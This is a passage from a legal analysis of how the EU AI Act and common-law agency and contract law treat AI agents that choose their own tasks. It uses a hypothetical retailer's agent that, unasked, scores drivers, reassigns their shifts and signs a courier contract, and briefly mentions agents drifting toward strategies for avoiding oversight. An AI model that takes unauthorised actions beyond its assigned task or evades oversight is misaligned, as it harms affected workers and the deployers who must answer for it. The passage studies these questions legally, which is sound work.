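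There are decent reasons for this rule. Without it, a vendor could reduce its duties by being vague, and a competitor that honestly listed staff scheduling among its agent's uses would be worse off. The Act also counts sales materials as evidence of purpose, which would achieve little if promising that an agent can do anything didn't commit the vendor to any particular use. The rule would also place the duties on a firm that can, before the sale, build in logs and a way for people to intervene, which are useful even for tasks nobody predicted.

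The main practical objection is that most general-purpose agents would be classed as high-risk. DLA Piper observes that many providers advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, and warns that the presumption "may set a high bar" for them. These vendors would have to meet requirements that assume a known task. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems must declare accuracy levels in the instructions, and that measuring accuracy requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is unclear what figure a vendor should declare for an agent that might mark exams, assess borrowers and rank drivers. Technical standards would help, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

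Defenders of the rule can answthat high-risk systems are still allowed, and that a vendor can avoid the status by excluding the listed uses. A vendor that advertises its agent for recruitment has little reason to complain when regulators treat recruitment as an intended purpose. I find this persuasive for such vendors, but less so for one that only meant its agent to be flexible, since it must now check its brochures for every use in Annex III.

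The rule also faces legal objections. Article 3(12) requires the provider to have specified the use, and a brochure that promises help with any business task specifies very little. Paragraph 12 relies partly on uses being "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that Article 3(13) applies to uses outside the intended purpose. Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose, so the legislature evidently did not expect all of them to be high-risk from the start. A fair reply is that systems with proper exclusions would still fit that description. The Court of Justice could accept or reject the rule, but it seems safest for products that providers sell as able to do nearly everything.

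Exclusions also limit what the rule can do about self-chosen tasks. The European Commission asks for clear and consistent descriptions, not technical blocks, so a vendor could exclude staff management in every document and still sell an agent that can manage staff. If the agent then does so without the deployer having chosen that use, Premise 1 fails again, because the only thing specified in advance was the vendor's exclusion.

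### A purpose fixed in advance

A deeper criticism is that no description written before sale can capture what an agent will do. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that the Act's foundational flaw is its reliance on a "static" intended purpose. It concludes that, because an agent chooses each action based on the last result, all the agent's intermediate actions are "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer".

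That conclusion is too strong, because a developer who can't predict an agent's exact steps may still be able to predict the kinds of task it will choose. Nobody can predict which driver an agent will move to which shift, but a developer can easily foresee that an agent with a target for reducing complaints and access to shift schedules might start moving drivers.

Osmond and Jego themselves offer a reply when they address the UK data protection regulator's worry that an agent's purposes may be too wide. They say its purpose is "strictly bound by the system prompt" (its standing instructions) and by the tools it can access. If so, people set an agent's range of tasks and can describe it in advance. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that every intermediate action is unforeseeable. Their answer also treats what an agent can do as its intended purpose, but the access that lets it answer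 a complaint about a late delivery may also let it rank the drivers.

The criticism is more convincing about timing. The vendor has to classify the agent before it reaches the market, but the retailer connected the shift schedules afterwards, and the operations manager set the target later still. The vendor could foresee that some customers would do something similar, but not which ones. A purpose fixed when the agent is sold can cover such tasks only if the vendor describes it very broadly, as paragraph 12 in effect does, or if someone reconsiders it whenever the agent gets new tools or goals.

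### The drivers under three sets of documents

Scoring drivers and reassigning their shifts fall under the employment heading of Annex III if the vendor's intended purpose includes them. The European Commission gives a very similar example, in which a retail or logistics company's scheduling system ranks workers by punctuality, declined shifts and customer ratings, and gives the most important shifts to the best performers. That system is high-risk and cannot be exempt. Systematically evaluating drivers would be enough to fall under the heading even if no shifts were reassigned, and the heading also covers self-employed drivers.

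Assigning work by availability, a required licence or distance from the delivery address normally falls outside the heading. But an agent that had been scheduling drivers by distance could bring its work under the heading by adding one column for complaints per driver, which is an obvious addition if it has been told to reduce complaints.

Suppose the vendor presents the agent as suitable for any business process and doesn't mention staff management. Under paragraph 12, the agent was high-risk from the day it went on sale, and would have been even if it had never scored a driver. Once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor has to meet the provider's duties and the retailer has to meet the deployer's. If the vendor had instead sold the agent only for answering customers' complaints, again without mentioning staff management, its materials would not present it as broadly applicable, and driver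 scoring would probably be outside its intended purpose.

A vendor that excludes staff management only in its terms of service is in a weak position. The exclusion fails if the vendor's sales presentation shows the agent drawing up rotas. It will probably also fail if the presentation is broad but never mentions staff. The vendor can argue that it did not promote the use, but the European Commission expects limits to appear in all the materials, and an operations manager may never read the terms.

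The outcome changes if the vendor excludes staff management in every document and technically blocks the agent from opening personnel files or saving employee ratings. The exclusions alone would probably keep the agent out of the high-risk category, but the blocks make it harder to use the agent for staff management and show that the vendor intends the exclusions seriously.

The agent could still get around them. It might count complaints per van in the delivery records, use the shift schedule to see who was driving, and rearrange the shifts accordingly, without opening a personnel file or saving a rating. The vendor's intended purpose would be the same, so the agent would still not be high-risk on this basis. If other customers reported the same behaviour, it would be foreseeable misuse, but only providers of high-risk systems have a duty to assess such misuse. The drivers would have to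 rely on other laws, such as data protection, unless the retailer had changed the agent's intended purpose and so become its provider under Article 25.

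## When a change of use makes a deployer the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act can turn the furniture retailer from the deployer of its agent into the provider, with the duties of a manufacturer for software it did not write. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways for a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
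- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This can be a general-purpose system.

The simplest trigger is using one's own name. If the retailer put its brand on a high-risk agent, it would become the provider, although the two companies could agree that the vendor keeps the obligations. The other two triggers do not mention such agreements.

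Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system reaches the market or goes into service, that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. (A conformity assessment checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before sale.) The change must also affect the system's compliance or modify the purpose that the provider had assessed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) stresses that the modified system counts as a "new" AI system and needs a new assessment. EU product liability law defines the term separately.

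A substantial modification makes a deployer the provider only if the system was already high-risk, and a change of purpose does so only if it was not. The vendor's brochures therefore also help determine which of these can apply to the retailer.

The change-of-purpose trigger applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". A vendor could therefore sell an agent for every business task, wrongly treat it as low-risk, and then argue that the first customer to use it on staff had become the provider. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because the vendor would be benefiting from its own mistake.

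### What the vendor still owes

Under Article 25(2), once someone else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". The vendor would lose the role for the retailer's agent but keep it for the agents it sells to everyone else. It would also have to cooperate closely with the retailer. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

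The vendor can avoid these duties if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception would also keep the vendor as the provider, because under its wording "this paragraph" does not apply, and the same paragraph releases the vendor from that role. The legislature probably did not intend this, since the rest of the sentence is only about cooperation and documents.

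The exclusions that keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category under the Commission's draft guidelines probably also free the vendor from its duty under Article 25(2) to cooperate with a new provider. A customer that becomes the provider by changing the agent's purpose may therefore have to document and test software it cannot inspect, with no right to the vendor's help.

Article 25(4) might fill the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on information and technical access, and it has no similar exception. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, finds it unclear whether a vendor exempt from the other duty must still meet this one. The paper adds that the Act does not appear to oblige a new provider to tell the original one that anything has changed. When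 an agent chooses its own tasks, the new provider may also be unaware of the change.

### From a recruiting tool to a drifting agent

Schnurr considers several uses of one chat-style general-purpose system, which its provider did not market as high-risk. In the clearest case, a company builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) because it has given the general-purpose system a new purpose, even though it has not altered the system technically.

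In another case, a company licenses the system as an assistant for all its employees. The human resources staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of the candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr considers it less clear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. Similar doubts arise when university teachers use the system to draft exam questions and sample answers but grade the exams themselves.

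Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate rules. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, and some of them would benefit from a high threshold. But the concern is reasonable, because few employers could run a conformity assessment whenever someone in human resources found a new use for a chatbot. There is no numerical threshold for a change of purpose like the one for fine-tuning general-purpose models. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a firm that fine-tunes such a model as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

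In the last case, the system's provider adds the ability to plan and use external tools. Once the agent is connected to a company's information systems, it may start contributing to high-risk purposes that nobody at the company deployed it for. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

The clause is hard to apply because it compares an old purpose with a new one and makes whoever replaced the old one responsible. The company with the recruiting tool plainly replaced the purpose. The human resources staff may have done so gradually, through many small choices. The drifting agent's behaviour has changed, but perhaps nobody chose a new purpose for it. General-purpose systems also usually lack an initial conformity assessment against which to judge how far the behaviour has moved.

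In Schnurr's last case, the only deliberate change is the provider's decision to add the agentic features. That arguably makes the provider a better candidate for responsibility than the customer, but Article 25(1) covers changes made by other parties. The provider's responsibility would have to come from how it described the upgraded product.

Schnurr asks for official guidance on such agents. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but sets no deadline. The Commission said in May 2026 that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that would explain all three triggers in more detail. Neither these nor the guidelines on substantial modification appear to have come out by early December 2026.

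### Changes in behaviour during operation

A high-risk agent, unlike Schnurr's general-purpose system, should have an assessed baseline. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which its behaviour can depart from that baseline while it is running:

- In anticipated adaptation, the agent picks tools from a documented list or uses information from the current session. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this, it is not a substantial modification.
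- In continuous learning, the agent updates its model from data gathered in use. This may be a substantial modification if the conformity assessment did not cover it. Schnurr points out that Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.
- In emergent drift, the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, builds up memories that change how it works, or develops strategies for avoiding oversight.

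Driver scoring could belong to the first or the third group. It is anticipated adaptation if the vendor assessed the agent for staff scheduling and tested it on performance data. It is drift if the vendor assessed the agent only for, say, screening job applicants, and the agent later combined delivery records with shift schedules to judge drivers. Bristows notes that all three kinds of change may look identical from the outside.

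The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules, gives little help when an agent's behaviour changes gradually. Under it, a software change creates a new product if three conditions hold: the change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate; the hazard changes or the risk rises; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues argue that this test suits discrete software updates. An agent's behaviour may shift a little every week, with no new version or sale. The *Blue Guide* also makes whoever modifies the product the manufacturer, but gradual drift may involve no such person.

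Nannini and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently be sold lawfully in the EU. They call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". If a provider cannot detect drift, it cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, so it cannot show that human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale meet the Act's requirements.

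The conclusion is wrong about timing, since the high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Its substance is more convincing, because a provider that does not know what its agent has started doing will struggle to show that anyone can oversee it. But the conclusion covers only untraceable drift, and many of the agent behaviours that worry people leave traces. A log of the agent's tool calls could show that it had opened the shift schedules and written a table of driver scores. It would be harder to notice that the agent had gradually come to weigh complaints from one district more heavily.

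Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. They also say that no published methods exist for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. If they are right, the lack of methods could keep many high-risk multi-agent systems off the market when the requirements begin to apply. It would not keep out an agent that starts outside the high-risk category and later drifts into it, because the Act does not require a conformity assessment for that agent at the start.

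### Agents that create other agents

An agent may also add new parts to itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents that can run code can write new functions, change their own prompts and create tools that remain available. For example, the retailer's agent might set up a second agent to review the drivers every Monday.

Bristows says that a lead agent and its sub-agents may be one AI system or several, depending on whether the sub-agents reach the market independently or serve only as internal components. The Monday agent is a component under that test because nobody sells it separately. If the system is high-risk, Article 3(23) applies to the system as a whole, and the issue is whether the vendor foresaw the new part in its assessment. A vendor could test the creation of sub-agents in general and limit what tools they receive, but it could hardly assess every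 job that a lead agent might give them.

The position changes if the lead agent builds the Monday agent outside the vendor's product, by renting another company's model and writing the surrounding software itself. This looks like a new AI system, so Article 25 does not obviously apply, because all three of its triggers concern a system already on the market or in service. A court would have to use the ordinary definition of a provider, which includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. The retailer arguably had the Monday agent developed, although software built it rather than a contractor, and the retailer never asked for it.

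Several agents can also together produce a change that isn't visible in any one of them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of two agents that each stay within their permissions but together break an organisation's rule. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital. One system estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses the estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after the operation. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its scores, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The update was part of a plan declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. Schnurr finds it unclear where the modification lies in such a chain and how to divide responsibility for it.

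### "They modify"

Use-based rules depend on actual use staying close to the specified use (premise 3) and on any departure being some person's act (premise 4). Article 25 can handle a failure of premise 3. It exists because customers put products to new uses, and it designates a new provider when they do. But it still depends on premise 4. In the phrase "they modify the intended purpose", "they" refers to the distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, all people or organisations.

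Article 3(23) is less demanding. It defines a substantial modification as "a change to an AI system" without specifying who makes it, so a change that an agent makes to itself could qualify. However, the corresponding trigger in Article 25(1)(b) again uses the words "they make", so an agent's own change might require a new conformity assessment without making the retailer the provider. The vendor would presumably have to carry out the assessment, perhaps for a change it did not know about.

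A person can modify something without intending to, for example by shrinking a jumper in a hot wash. Modifying a purpose by accident is harder, because a purpose is normally something that someone has in mind. Article 3(12) also defines the intended purpose as the one the vendor describes in its documents, which the retailer cannot rewrite. The clause therefore has to mean something like giving the system a different purpose from the one the vendor documented.

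*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes the clause more loosely, saying that a general-purpose system becomes high-risk "if it is used for a high-risk purpose". That would cover the retailer fairly easily if an agent's self-chosen task counts as the deployer's use, as the better reading of "deployer" suggests. But the legislature wrote "modify" when it could have written "use".

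### Four readings of a self-chosen task

On one reading, the retailer modified the agent's purpose when it gave the agent broad access. The text does not specify how a deployer must modify a purpose, so the retailer's conduct could be enough. Schnurr lists new tools, new data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that can alter a high-risk system's risks. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises developers to review an agent's classification whenever they change its data access or tools. Osmond and Jego go further and say that a deployer who takes an openly available model, adds software that lets it act in a loop and connects it to a live database has "fundamentally altered the system's agency".

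These examples only partly support the reading. Osmond and Jego's deployer has built a new system and is probably its provider under the ordinary definition, whereas the retailer connected a finished product to its own records. In AAIF's example, someone connects a document summariser to hiring records and also asks it to rank applicants, but nobody asked the retailer's agent to rank anyone.

If the access reading is right, the provider's duties pass from the vendor to the retailer. The main objection is that this reading cannot explain when the purpose changed. If it changed when the retailer connected the shift schedules, every customer that connects a general-purpose agent to similar records might become a provider, even if the agent never evaluates anyone. If it changed only when the agent started scoring, the agent's action changed it, rather than the retailer's.

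On another reading, the use was always within the provider's purpose. Article 3(12), which takes sales materials into account, and the draft guidelines' rule on broadly marketed systems support this reading. *Boiling the Frog* takes the same view of its job-application example. The vendor would then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the day of sale, and the retailer would remain a deployer. Article 25(1)(c) would not apply because the purpose would not have changed.

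The main objection, which Hacker and Holweg raised before the draft guidelines appeared, is that Article 25(1)(c) would be pointless if every general-purpose system were already high-risk. The draft guidelines largely avoid this problem by not treating systems with proper exclusions as high-risk, but for those systems this reading does not settle what happens when the agent ignores the exclusion.

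A vendor might instead argue that the change was foreseen and so doesn't count as a modification. Article 3(23) covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and Article 43(4) exempts learning that the provider determined in advance. If the vendor assessed the agent for choosing among several staff-management tasks, driver scoring could be one of them. The vendor would then remain the provider and the retailer the deployer, and neither would need a new assessment.

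The weakness is that many agents have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no document in which anyone could have foreseen the change. Article 25(1)(c), which applies to systems outside the high-risk category, has no exception for foreseen changes. Even for an assessed agent, a general warning that it "may select further tasks" should not be enough to treat a change as foreseen. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider has an incentive to cover every possible change with a general statement and test very little. Nannini and colleagues reasonably require the provider to have documented and tested the behaviour and assessed its risks.

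The remaining reading takes "they modify" literally, so no role shifts because no person modified anything. The vendor has not changed its documents, and nobody at the retailer gave the agent a new purpose. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* mildly support this reading, stating that an AI system's evolution has, "in principle", no legal implications. But they add that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such developments, and that substantial modifications may require a renewed assessment.

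The main objection to this reading is that an agent that was outside the high-risk category stays outside it, even while doing what the high-risk rules exist to control. A company would be better off giving its agent a broad goal and paying little attention than openly deciding to evaluate its staff. EU courts interpret legislation partly by its aims, so a court could well hesitate over a result that rewards inattention.

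These readings do not all apply to the same cases. If the vendor's purpose includes staff management, the agent is already high-risk, and the remaining question is whether the assessment covered the change. The retailer could still become the provider if it connected the agent to data that the assessment did not cover and this affected compliance. If the vendor's purpose excludes staff management, the question is whether the retailer modified that purpose through the access it gave the agent, or whether nobody modified it.

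In that second situation, the text better supports the view that nobody modified the purpose, at least until someone at the retailer discovers the scores. If a manager then keeps using them, the retailer has given the agent a new purpose, much as the company that built a recruiting tool did. A court could set an earlier date by holding that the retailer modified the purpose as soon as its goal and the access it granted made driver scoring an obvious next step. Retailers would then have less to gain from failing to monitor their agents, but Article 25 doesn't specify how obvious the step would have to be.

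### The drivers' scores under each reading

Suppose the agent begins to score the retailer's drivers and reassign their shifts (act (a)) in 2028, after the high-risk duties have started to apply:

| Reading | Who is the provider | What follows for the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer modified the purpose by granting access | The retailer | The high-risk rules protect them, but the retailer may not know this or be able to comply |
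| Scoring was always within the vendor's purpose | The vendor | The vendor should have tested the agent for such uses before sale, and the retailer has to oversee the scores and inform the drivers |
| The vendor's assessment foresaw the scoring | The vendor, with no new assessment | They have the same protection, provided that the vendor really tested driver scoring |
| Nobody modified the purpose | The vendor, but of a system that is not high-risk | They have no protection under the high-risk rules and depend on other laws |

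The dates matter most if the vendor has excluded staff management from all its materials. Suppose the retailer connects the shift schedules in March, the agent starts scoring drivers in April, and the operations manager finds the scores in June. On the access reading, the retailer becomes the provider in March or April without knowing it, and is in breach almost immediately because it has no conformity assessment. If nobody modified the purpose, the retailer is still an ordinary deployer when the manager finds the scores.

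If the manager then turns the scoring off and undoes the shift changes, the retailer would probably stay out of the provider's role. If the manager instead uses the scores for July's rota, the retailer would probably become the provider and need a conformity assessment for an agent it did not build. Because the vendor excluded this use, it could refuse to help under Article 25(2). Turning the scoring off would be sensible for most retailers, though it would not compensate a driver who had already lost two months of well-paid shifts.

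## When an AI agent's contracts bind the person it acts for

The furniture retailer's agent also signed a one-year contract with a courier (act (b)). The AI Act does not determine whether the retailer must honour it. In common-law countries, that depends on contract law and on agency law, which governs how one person's acts change another person's legal position. Courts have long used both to hold businesses responsible for deals that nobody in charge had seen, so both are easier to apply than the AI Act to an act that no person chose.

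### How a legal agent binds a principal

The standard US text is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow although it does not bind them. It defines agency as a relationship of trust in which the principal agrees that a legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. A contract that the legal agent makes can bind the principal in three ways:

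- Under actual authority, the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the contract made. The principal may have said so expressly or implied it, for instance through the nature of the task.
- Under apparent authority, the other party reasonably believes that the legal agent has authority, and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. The legal agent's own assurances are not enough.
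- By ratification, the principal accepts an unauthorised contract afterwards, for example by knowingly taking its benefits.

In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott discusses two US cases that show the fine distinctions courts draw when applying apparent authority. In one, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a company had given an email address on its domain to a man who shared its offices but held no position there. He ordered scrap railcars, took them away and paid with a cheque for about $115,000, which bounced. The court held that the address showed some association with the company but no authority to buy railcars. It reasoned that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president.

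In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company told its representative to promise singers payment only out of each recital's revenue. The representative instead hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The company had to pay, because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit.

### Why the Restatement treats a program as a tool

Only a person can be a principal or a legal agent. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines "person" to include individuals, organisations and governments that can hold rights and owe duties. The comment to that section classes computer programs, at least for the present, as instruments of the people who use them. DeMott, the Restatement's reporter, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same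 as with any other machine. DeMott rejects a comparison with an employee who goes off on a "frolic", or private errand, for which the employer can sometimes escape liability.

It follows that an AI agent has no authority to exceed. The retailer could tell the courier that an employee had no power to sign, but it could not make that argument about a fax machine. On this view, an AI agent's user may have to honour everything it agrees to, including contracts that a human assistant could not have made. The remaining limits come from contract law. For example, a party that knows an apparent offer is a mistake may be unable to enforce it.

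Courts have sometimes justified the instrument view by pointing to the programmer's control. In a 1972 case, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer because a computer operates only on information and directions from its human programmers. That reason does not fit AI agents very well. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also regard AI agents as software, but they accept that agents built on language models seem to have "no discrete limits" to the actions they can generate. The instrument view is easier to defend if it rests on the user's decision to do business through the software.

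### Statutes on automated contracting

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA) is in force in the District of Columbia and every state except New York. The Act calls programs that act without human review "electronic agents", but treats them as tools. Under section 14, enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature as *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The retailer therefore cannot escape the courier contract merely because nobody there knew about it.

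Section 14 does not determine whom the contract binds. Another section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the drafters counted the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. They were thinking of preset programs, but they also foresaw software that would learn and write its own instructions, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The federal statute, E-SIGN, is less definite. As the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, it protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable.

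The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a state enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same input can produce different outputs. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not done so, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

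This wording seems to raise the same difficulty as the AI Act, since the retailer used its agent to reduce complaints, not to hire couriers. But UNCITRAL (2025), in its guide to the Model Law, takes "that purpose" to mean carrying out the action, and judges it objectively, whatever the person's actual state of mind. The aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. That person need not know what the system was doing.

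The guide does not bind national courts, so one could read the phrase more narrowly. But Article 7(3) itself prevents anyone from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, so attribution under the Model Law does not depend on having chosen the particular task. The contract would almost certainly be attributable to the retailer, because it deployed the agent, set its target and would receive the courier's services.

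Attribution is only the first step, and the Model Law leaves its consequences mostly to other law. An optional provision, Article 8, deals with surprises. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

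The parties can agree on a different rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for such agreements, being developed with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not approved the terms when the latest draft appeared in May.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for automated statements. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought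 two full-price flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused the application, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

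The case is weaker authority for AI agents than its fame suggests. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. It did not hold the airline to a contract on the chatbot's terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a comment on the decision, Sookman (2024) suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. Sookman also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI at all.

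Low (2024), a legal scholar writing to a mailing list, thought a company may make representations through either a predictable or a partly random system, but must expect liability if they turn out to be false. Low seems right to treat the system's statements as the company's. Unpredictability could still affect how much care is reasonable, and a company that knows its chatbot invents answers should probably check it more closely. Air Canada's chatbot was also doing the job the company had given it, answering customers' questions, whereas the retailer's agent had taken on a new job.

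### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts made through trading software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used the software to trade on it. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written almost all of the software. It needed a price even when the exchange had too few orders, so he programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

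In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own price-quoting program, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's system then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was at or very near B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Thirteen trades moved about 3,092 bitcoin into B2C2's account. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

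Quoine relied mainly on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a mistaken party from a contract if the other side knew of the mistake. The majority of the court rejected this defence for two reasons. First, the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the price or any other term. Second, B2C2 did not have the required knowledge of the mistake.

No human knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It chose the programmer's, because both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The court therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The court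 was also willing to consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned after the program was written, up to the moment of the contract.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any human trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental mistake. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown", so he evidently recognised one. Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since the parties could easily have reversed them and nobody had shown that reversing them would harm third parties.

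The majority's focus on the programmer helps little when no programmer foresaw the deal. No one wrote a rule that made the retailer's agent hire a courier, and the engineers who built the agent and its model work for other companies. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state is relevant when a party contracts through such a system with no human involved at the time. If no one's is, companies could profit from other people's obvious mistakes by leaving their trading to AI agents.

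Parts of *Quoine* still apply to AI agents, however. A contract can exist even if no human knew of it. But the majority relied partly on the parties' willingness to accept whatever their programs did within programmed limits, and an AI agent's limits may be much vaguer. The knowledge of the person running the software also matters. If the operations manager saw the agent about to accept a supplier's obvious pricing error and let it continue, the retailer could hardly claim ignorance. That person doesn't have to foresee the exact mistake, because the court asked about the type of mistake. It might therefore be enough that a company knew its agent regularly took advantage of misprints.

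Mance's approach is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not require a programmer to have foreseen anything. Its disadvantage is uncertainty, since a contract could remain open to challenge until someone reads it. In fast markets, the goods may have changed hands several times by then.

AI agents also produce a kind of evidence that B2C2's software did not. An agent might write "this price looks like an error" in its log just before accepting the price. If the agent is an instrument, that sentence is machine output, and nobody at the company knew of the error unless they read the log. A human legal agent's knowledge, by contrast, can count as the principal's.

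### Applying authority rules by analogy

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, proposes treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents. It argues that this would protect both the people who use the programs and the people who deal with them. A court could take the smaller step of applying the authority rules without making the software a legal agent.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers the question unsettled in the United States, but explains how an AI agent might have authority to bind its user. A command, a setting or a permission could show express authority. A user who repeatedly let an agent do a certain kind of task might have given it implied authority. A company could create apparent authority by placing the agent on its website or using it to deal with customers. Because actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes,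 the test must be adapted for AI. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have believed if given the same instructions and access.

The best argument for the analogy is that AI agents, unlike typewriters, have discretion. Agency law has long dealt with people who receive a general task and choose how to do it, and it distinguishes a purchasing manager's authority from a night watchman's. The instrument view makes no such distinction, so a company might have to honour a huge order placed by an agent it had set up only to answer emails. Kolt (2026) also finds agency law useful for identifying problems of discretion and loyalty in AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at great speed.

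The best argument for the instrument view is that the user can control the risk and the other party usually cannot. For example, the retailer can see permissions that are hidden from the courier. Desai and Riedl add that technical limits may restrain software more effectively than the law restrains people, and they emphasise application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which an agent sends requests to other services. A retailer can often stop its agent from signing contracts by blocking the relevant channel, which is more useful than arguing afterwards about whether the agent had authority.

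The analogy could also leave the other party without compensation. If a human signs without authority, the other party can usually claim against that human. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so a courier that lost a dispute over the agent's authority might have no one to claim from. The instrument view therefore seems the better starting point when the other party had no warning, though contract law can still take account of what that party knew.

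### The courier contract

Suppose the retailer's agent wrote to the courier from an address on the retailer's domain and accepted the courier's standard terms for a year. The result depends on what the courier knew:

| What the courier knew | If the agent is an instrument | If authority rules apply by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual; it thought an employee was writing | The contract binds the retailer | The email address alone is not enough, but a purchasing title or a history of similar orders might be |
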